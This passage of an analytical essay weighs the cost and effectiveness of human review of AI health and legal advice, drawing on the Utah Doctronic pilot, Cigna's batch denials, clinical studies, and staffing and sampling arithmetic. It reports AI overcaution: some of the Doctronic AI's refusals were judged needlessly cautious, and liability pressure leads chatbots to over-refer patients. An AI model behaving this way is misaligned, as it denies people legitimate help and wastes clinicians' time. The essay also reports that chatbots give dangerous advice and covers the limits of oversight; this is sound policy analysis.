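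Finally, the US has too few radiologists for the scans that doctors already order. When there is a backlog, software can reduce the time radiologists spend on each scan and still leave them all fully employed, because they get through the queue faster. High pay and thousands of vacancies therefore show that AI has not yet reduced the need for radiologists enough to clear the backlog, but they don't show that AI has increased that need.

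### How long it takes to train more experts

A radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so an American who starts four years of medical school in 2027 would finish training in 2036 or 2037. A shortage of people able to check AI advice could therefore last a decade even if medical schools and hospitals expanded now.

Hospitals increased the number of radiology residency positions by about a third between 2010 and 2025, to 1,449, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. But the number of practising radiologists rose by only 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306. Relative to population, the increase was smaller, from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 Americans.

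One reason is that more radiologists are leaving. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that the share who left each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. In a workforce of 38,000, that is about 530 more departures a year, equivalent to more than a third of the residency positions offered in 2025. Persuading experienced radiologists to stay would increase the supply much sooner than training new ones.

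Long-run forecasts suggest little relief from the shortage of radiologists. The US had 37,482 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023 and will have 47,119 in 2055 if the number of residency positions stays at its 2024 level, according to HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055*. That is an increase of 26%, about the same as the expected growth in CT scans. If radiologists keep leaving at the rate they have since the pandemic, the increase will be 21%.

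Projections for all physicians vary so much that they are hard to use. *Physician Workforce* (2024), from the US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), projected a shortage of 187,130 full-time physicians in 2037. *Which specialties will be hit hardest by the physician shortage?* (2026), from Advisory Board, reports a newer HRSA projection of 141,160 by 2038, though ACR gives that number for 2028 and 158,990 for 2038. *The National Physician Shortage* (2025) reports an Association of American Medical Colleges projection of 13,500 to 86,000 by 2036.

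According to ACR, the shortage of 141,160 physicians in the newer projection is 11% of the number the country needs, which puts the total need at about 1.3 million. If AI advice added 1% to physicians' work, the US would need about 13,000 more of them. That is about nine times the number of radiology residency positions offered in 2025, but it is far smaller than the differences between the projections, so nobody could detect it from the forecast shortage. Lawyers qualify faster than doctors, after three years of law school in most of the US. The supply of federal judges is the least flexible, since only Congress can add judgeships.

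### Whether AI removes the work that trains experts

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, contains a model in which AI shrinks the future supply of checkers while increasing the need for them. It ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate, from 0 to 1, and gives each task two costs:

**cost to automate = difficulty ÷ computing power and knowledge**

**cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience**

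The feedback delay is the time it takes for a mistake to be discovered. A programmer sees some errors in milliseconds, but a badly drafted will may cause no trouble until the client dies. An experienced lawyer can often foresee the trouble, which is why experience makes verifying easier.

In the model, people automate a task when that costs less than the human wage, and verify the result when that costs less than they are willing to spend on checking. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating every task but doesn't change the cost of verifying, so more tasks become cheap enough to automate but too expensive to check. For example, a tenant who will pay $50 to have a chatbot's letter checked would leave it unchecked if a lawyer charges $150.

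Experience grows when people do routine work or practise on simulated cases, and it fades at a constant rate. It eventually settles at:

**experience = (routine work + simulated practice) ÷ rate of fading**

Suppose people spend half their time on routine work, do no simulated practice, and lose 10% of their experience each year. Their experience settles at 5 (0.5 ÷ 0.1). If AI takes over half the routine work, their experience gradually falls to 2.5, and verifying a given task eventually costs twice as much. Half of this decline happens in about the first seven years, so an employer who automated its trainees' work could save money for years before noticing a shortage of people able to check the results.

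Catalini, Hui and Wu prove that the gap widens as computing power grows if human experience doesn't keep up, and that reducing routine work reduces people's experience and makes checking costlier. But they assume that automation reduces the routine work people do. AI could instead increase it, for example if cheaper legal services brought in enough new clients.

The model also takes wages and the amount people will spend on checking as given. This is a serious omission, because if checkers became scarce, their pay should rise and more people should train. In a later extension, wages rise faster than experience does. An expert with twice the experience might then charge three times as much an hour and verify a task in half the time, so each check would cost 50% more. Taken literally, this reverses the earlier result, since a loss of experience would make checking cheaper. The future cost of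 checking therefore depends on how experts' pay responds, which the model doesn't derive.

The idea is still plausible for radiology. Researchers in Denmark have used past chest X-rays to study whether AI could report the normal ones without a radiologist. If hospitals adopted such a system, trainees would see fewer of the normal images that teach them what a healthy chest looks like. Similarly, if people used chatbots for simple leases and minor infections, junior lawyers and doctors would get fewer easy cases. Simulated practice could replace some of this experience, and it should work particularly well in radiology because hospitals have large archives of scans from patients whose diagnosis is now known.

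Catalini, Hui and Wu cite an earlier version of a US payroll study as evidence that junior work is disappearing. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends that study to June 2026. It uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving. They were concentrated in occupations where people use AI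 to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the US and Britain.

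Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three other studies, by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues, that found no widespread fall in employment in AI-exposed jobs. Their own results are compatible with these, because a total for all ages can hide a fall among the youngest workers. In the ADP data, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for all occupations.

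The payroll study is weak evidence about doctors and lawyers, because few Americans qualify in either profession by the age of 25. The young workers in the data are mostly in other occupations, such as software development and customer service. The figures for new lawyers and radiologists show no shortage of openings. A record share of 2024's law graduates found jobs, and hospitals offered a record number of diagnostic radiology residencies in 2025. But a trainee with a position can still miss the practice she needs if AI deals with the easy cases before she sees them.

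## Requiring a professional to check AI advice

If people can't reliably tell good AI advice from bad, an obvious remedy is to have a professional check it before anyone acts on it. Engineers and lawyers call this a human in the loop. The check is useful only if it catches mistakes, and it takes up the time of doctors and lawyers, whose numbers grow slowly. A rule that requires checking can therefore add to the oversight burden.

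### What the law requires now

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that triages emergency patients and software that helps judges research and apply the law. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

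Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a hospital could comply by having one nurse oversee hundreds of triage recommendations and step in when something looks wrong. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, where two people usually have to confirm a match.

The duty hasn't started. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, the law firm Cooley reports. It will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, a date the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms. For AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, it will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

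Even then, most consumer AI will probably fall outside Article 14. A system's category depends largely on what its maker intends it to be used for, so a general-purpose chatbot doesn't become a triage system just because someone asks it whether to go to hospital.

Some US states have stricter rules for a narrower problem, an insurer's refusal to pay for care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can make that decision, and they must consider the patient's history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgment and can't rely solely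 on someone else's recommendation.

These laws let insurers approve claims with software. This reduces the number of checks and focuses them on decisions that could harm the patient. But neither law sets a minimum time for a review.

### Approval in name only

A doctor can sign a decision without reviewing it. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software checked each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. Doctors then signed the rejections for the mismatches in batches.

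Cigna replied that this was simple sorting software, and that it used the process only after treatment, so nobody went without care. That may be true, but patients can still get the bill if their insurer won't pay. The example is more worrying because the software was much cruder than a chatbot. A reviewer has less reason to doubt a chatbot's fluent explanation than a mismatch between two codes.

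Completing 300,000 reviews takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours, or about 3,100 eight-hour shifts, at five minutes each. An insurer that has to pay for those shifts has a strong reason to accept doctors' signatures without careful review. A regulator could ask for the time spent on each case, which would expose one-second reviews, but doctors could still inflate the recorded time by leaving files open without reading them.

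### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing AI prescription renewals that doctors gradually stop checking. Officials there waived laws that keep AI from handling prescriptions, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for medicines that patients already take. The AI can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug.

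To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient proves her identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. Doctronic's software looks up her latest prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and new illnesses. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms and sets out three phases of review.

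| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The first two phases can show whether the AI makes common mistakes, but they are too small to rule out rare ones. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and each patient requests one renewal. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous renewal is 22% in the first 250 patients and 71% in the first 1,250. The state could therefore reasonably move to Phase 3 after a perfect record even if the AI endangers one patient in 1,000.

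In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made. State officials refused. They pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and said that the AI would have to show consistent safety before Phase 2 (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The first argument is a good one for Phase 1, but it won't apply once doctors review only a sample of renewals.

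The early results are encouraging, with some reservations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that during the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

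The 97% approval rate is generous because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The second doctor might have objected to some of the other 91% if shown them. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

Doctors agreed with only 69% of the AI's clinical refusals and called the rest overly cautious. Each needless refusal takes up a doctor's time. If the AI keeps refusing 28% of requests and a doctor has to deal with all of them, doctors in Phase 3 will still handle about a third of requests, because they will see the 28 refusals in every 100 plus four to seven renewals picked for review. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would save doctors' time but would probably also let through some renewals that a doctor should have stopped.

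About three months into the pilot, officials had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a deliberate attacker might exploit, though officials thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

Under the agreement, the state promises not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. So from Phase 2 onwards, a prescription may carry the name of a doctor who hasn't looked at it, which recalls the Cigna case. The arrangement is at least transparent, and it is fairer than disciplining doctors for decisions they didn't make.

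Utah's method also needs few reviewers. The state has asked for help evaluating about 40 more pilot proposals. If each needed 1,250 five-minute reviews, all 40 would take about 520 shifts. A state could staff that many because each pilot covers a narrow task and the reviewing mostly stops.

### How long a check takes

The most thorough form of review saves no time. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes a Google trial in which patients talked to AMIE before seeing their own doctor. Another physician watched every conversation live over a video call, could stop the chat if it seemed likely to cause harm, and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors.

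In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, physicians supervised 100 patient conversations with AMIE and didn't stop any of them. They spoke up about the content three times: to rule out an emergency, to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE when it treated a past operation as upcoming. This suggests that live supervisors would spend most of their time watching conversations that need no correction. But 100 conversations are too few to show that dangerous ones are extremely rare, because an AI that needed stopping in 3% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 without a stop.

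The patients' own doctors were supposed to read the transcript before the visit. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they said they hadn't had a chance to. Staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records, so better software would solve part of the problem. But some doctors disliked getting the material outside the time they normally set aside to prepare, since they then had to review the same patient twice.

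The French company Alan uses a slightly looser system for its medical chatbot, Mo. A general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. The doctor then reads the whole conversation and writes a summary for the patient.

A doctor can save time by reviewing a case after an AI has interviewed the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. A version of the AI system AMIE interviewed each patient without giving personal medical advice, then drafted a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message to the patient. An experienced doctor edited the drafts and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

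Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. The comparison uses consultation times from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. If it is right, a doctor can oversee five AI consultations in the time it takes to hold three of her own. That would help a busy clinic, but it is a small gain compared with the number of people who use chatbots. The doctors also said reviewing was mentally tiring, partly because the AI's notes were long.

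The time clinicians spend reviewing patient records gives a rough idea of how long checking AI advice would take. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds reviewing a patient's record for each visit before they got AI summaries, and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterward. One minute is therefore optimistic for a check that includes the patient's history, and five minutes is reasonable if the doctor also has to read and correct the chatbot's answer.

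### Correcting drafts can take longer than writing

Many American clinics already use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician must read each draft before sending it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of such tools. In a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they sent longer replies. Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading or writing time at another health system, although the clinicians felt less exhausted.

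One reason is that clinicians use few of the drafts: 20% in Garcia and colleagues' study and 12% in another. Suppose a draft takes 20 seconds to read and a usable one saves a minute of writing. If one draft in five is usable, the average saving is 12 seconds a message, less than the 20 seconds spent reading. The drafts save time overall only if more than a third are usable.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, likewise reports low use and inconsistent savings. It also reports that clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts they used. More recently, researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors in a draft can cost the doctor time.

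Most of the studies in these reviews used GPT-4 or older models, and newer models should produce more usable drafts. But better drafts might make doctors read less carefully.

### What reviewers miss

Doctors missed most of the mistakes in a simulation of this kind of check. Twenty primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Researchers had put a factual error or a harmful omission into four of the drafts. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the error properly, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors thought the drafts were safe.

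By these figures, a check caught about 30% of the errors. The doctors knew that no real patient would read their replies, so they may have taken less care than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained a planted error, and a doctor who has approved several hundred good drafts in a row will probably find it harder to stay alert than one who sees a bad draft every few minutes.

Some errors that reviewers have to catch are serious. In a test by Shan Chen and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if the doctor sent them unchanged. If doctors caught 30% of these drafts, about 5% of all replies would still be dangerous.

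Checking can also make good advice worse. In Vedadi and colleagues' study, independent doctors rated the diagnoses before and after the reviewers edited them. By their ratings, the edits improved the AI's diagnosis in about four of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13. The same reviewers improved about 12 of the diagnoses drafted by less experienced doctors, and 10 of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

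Vedadi and colleagues suggest several reasons to be cautious about this result. The AI's diagnoses started out better, so they had more room to get worse. The reviewers had no training in the task, and they may have been editing with billing or the patient's understanding in mind, while the raters looked only at quality. Reviewers also fixed details that the AI had invented and added warnings about when to seek urgent care, which a rating of the diagnosis would not reflect.

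Still, the result is a problem for laws that require human approval, because they are based on the assumption that the professional is better at the task than the machine. If the AI usually makes the better diagnosis, a reviewer helps mainly by noticing missing facts and taking responsibility, and the reviewer's changes to the diagnosis will often be mistakes. The AI in this study ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times, so the problem has probably grown.

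### Reading the notes is not seeing the patient

A reviewer who works from a transcript can't see what it leaves out. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how much the missing information matters at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read comments from a language model and revised the plan if they wanted to. They changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients.

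Two groups of doctors then judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who read a selection of the notes afterwards preferred the plans that the health workers had revised with AI. The doctors at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

Laboratory tests supported the judgement of the doctors who had seen the patients. With AI advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that did. They didn't detect significantly more of these conditions.

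This is probably because the model and the academics were working from the same notes. Advice can make a plan fit the notes better without making it fit the patient, and someone who reads only the notes can't tell the difference. Studies that use such readers to judge medical AI may therefore overstate its benefits.

A doctor checking a chatbot's answers would be in the same position as the academics. The woman with a fever after chemotherapy never told the chatbot about her treatment, so a reviewer would have read sensible advice for an ordinary fever and might well have approved it. A careful reviewer could have asked whether she was taking any medicines or having treatment, but the check would then become a consultation, which takes much longer than a minute.

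### Staffing the checks

Suppose a law required a professional to check one answer a day for each of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health. At one minute each, the checks would fill about 83,000 eight-hour shifts every day. The next table also shows the effect of checking only answers about symptoms or a condition, which might be a fifth of the total.

| Answers checked each day | One minute each | Five minutes each |
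|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 83,000 shifts | 417,000 shifts |
| 8 million | 17,000 shifts | 83,000 shifts |

Because the service runs every day and a full-time reviewer works 220 days a year, filling 83,000 daily shifts would require about 138,000 reviewers, and filling 417,000 would require about 690,000. The US has roughly 1.1 million physicians, judging by the federal workforce projections. The 40 million users live all over the world, so American doctors wouldn't have to do all this work. But every country with many ChatGPT users would need reviewers, and most of these countries have fewer doctors per person than the US.

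Nurses and pharmacists could do some of the checking, and many answers about diets or insurance forms don't need a clinician to check them. On the other hand, the calculation assumes only one answer per person and leaves out legal questions and all other chatbots.

The cost would also be hard to recover. If a reviewer's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute check costs $12.50, and few users of a free chatbot would pay that for each question. Catalini, Hui and Wu describe this gap between cheap automation and expensive verification. A developer that had to pay for the checks would probably limit health questions, charge for them or press reviewers to work faster. Pressing reviewers would lead back to the 1.2-second reviews at Cigna.

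### How a small increase becomes a long wait

Hiring exactly enough reviewers for the average number of questions would still leave people waiting, because questions don't arrive evenly. The simplest model of a queue has one expert, people who arrive at random and cases that vary widely in length. If the expert can see more people per hour than arrive, the average time from arriving to finishing is:

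**average minutes = 60 ÷ (people the expert can see per hour − people who arrive per hour)**

An expert who spends 10 minutes on each person can see six people an hour. If five people arrive each hour, their visits last an average of 60 minutes, including 50 minutes of waiting. If 5.4 arrive, the average visit rises to 100 minutes. The 8% increase in arrivals makes the average visit 67% longer because it reduces the expert's spare capacity by 40%, from one person an hour to 0.6.

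Spending longer on each case has a similar effect. If five people still arrive each hour but each takes 11 minutes, the expert can see only about 5.5 an hour, and the average time rises to 132 minutes. So a doctor who spends one extra minute per patient correcting a chatbot can more than double the average time patients spend at the clinic.

Real clinics usually do better than this because they book appointments, which spreads out arrivals, and several doctors can share a queue. Some patients also give up and go home. But the model explains why a modest change in the burden might matter greatly in a busy clinic and go unnoticed in a quiet one. Conversely, if chatbots kept 8% of the patients at home, the average time would fall from 60 minutes to about 43.

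### Checking a sample

Inspectors in many industries test a sample of products instead of every item, and Utah will do the same with prescription renewals. The number of checks depends on how rare the error is, and hardly at all on how many people use the chatbot. If an answer has a probability p of containing a certain error, the chance of seeing at least one such error in n answers is:

**chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

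If an error occurs once in 1,000 answers, a professional who checks about 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes each, these checks take 250 hours, or about 31 shifts, compared with 417,000 shifts to check every answer.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the error when they see it. If they catch it only 30% of the time, as in the patient-message simulation, they need about 10,000 checks for the same result. That is still feasible, and reviewers who check fewer answers can spend longer on each.

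Sampling helps the developer find and fix a problem, but it doesn't protect the people who get bad answers before the fix. With 40 million answers a day, an error rate of one in 1,000 means 40,000 bad answers daily, and a sample of 3,000 would contain about three. A random sample can also miss problems that affect a small group. If one question in 10,000 comes from someone having chemotherapy, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 3,000 includes no answers to such patients. Reviewers can deliberately sample more answers to high-risk groups, but only if they can tell who is in those groups.

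### Checking only the riskiest answers

Another option is to send a doctor only the answers that could do serious harm. Suppose 1% of the 8 million daily answers about symptoms, or 80,000, are dangerous. A good filter might flag 90% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. Doctors would have about 468,000 answers to check each day. At five minutes each, that is about 4,900 shifts, compared with 83,000 for checking all 8 million.

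Only 15% of the flagged answers would be dangerous, so doctors would mostly be approving good advice, which is when automation bias is most likely. The filter would also miss 8,000 dangerous answers, which no doctor would see. If doctors caught 30% of the dangerous answers they saw, they would correct about 22,000 of the original 80,000. They might catch more than 30%, since a flag is a reason to be suspicious.

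The filter is the weak point because the risk often depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, as with the chemotherapy patient. A chatbot's confidence can also be a poor guide, as it was in the test of psychiatric emergencies.

Utah partly avoids this problem by limiting the AI to prescription renewals. A doctor has already prescribed the drug, and the software asks a fixed list of questions. Nobody can draw up such a list for a chatbot that takes questions about anything.

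### Letting another model check first

A second AI model can check every answer with almost no human time. Doctronic proposes this for all patient interactions, and Vedadi and colleagues used a separate program to screen each message for personal medical advice and rewrite it if necessary. Raters still thought that 10% of the conversations contained some such advice, though none of it was clear-cut. When three human raters labelled individual messages in earlier conversations for such advice, they agreed on only 80% of them.

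How much a second model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first model is wrong in 1% of answers and the second misses a tenth of those errors. If the second model's misses are unrelated to what caused the errors, the error rate falls to 0.1%. But if half the errors come from a gap that both models share, such as a mistake in the medical literature or a fact the patient left out, the second model misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so the rate falls only to 0.55%.

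An AI checker from another developer may share fewer of the first model's faults. Giving the checker the patient's medical records would help more, because they would show the chemotherapy. Someone also has to deal with the answers it rejects. If it wrongly rejected 2% of 40 million daily answers and sent them all to doctors, the doctors would have 800,000 extra answers to check each day. Having the chatbot answer again instead would avoid most of that work, but no professional would have checked the new answers.

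### Making the developer liable

Lawmakers could leave the checking to developers and make them pay for the harm their models' advice causes. A developer can correct the model for everyone, not just for the one patient whose answer a doctor corrects. Liability would encourage developers to find the cheapest effective mix of testing, sampling and human review, without a law fixing how many minutes a review must take.

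Under the Utah agreement, patients who are harmed keep all their legal remedies against Doctronic, which must also cover claims against the two state agencies that approved the pilot. This liability gives the company a reason to keep checking renewals after the agreement stops requiring a doctor to review every one.

Liability works poorly if victims can't recognise or prove the harm, which is common with credence goods such as medical advice. Even when the harm is clear, the developer can argue that the patient left out an important fact or should have seen a doctor. In Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients* (2026), Carolyn Jasik of Verily Health, a health technology company, doubts that a single AI service can fairly take responsibility for a whole clinical outcome when many organisations contribute to a patient's care. A developer could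 reasonably answer for the part it controls, such as whether its chatbot asked about other treatment before reassuring someone with a fever. But courts would need experts to decide what a competent chatbot should have asked, which adds to professionals' work.

Fear of lawsuits may also push developers to pass the risk on to doctors. The economists who ran the Sichuan trial think this is why the chatbot there recommended tests so freely and warned about medicines so often. Telling people to see a doctor is nearly always the safest answer for a developer. If stricter liability led even 1% of the 8 million people who ask about symptoms each day to make an unnecessary visit, doctors would have 80,000 more visits a day. At 10 minutes each, these would take up about 1,700 shifts.
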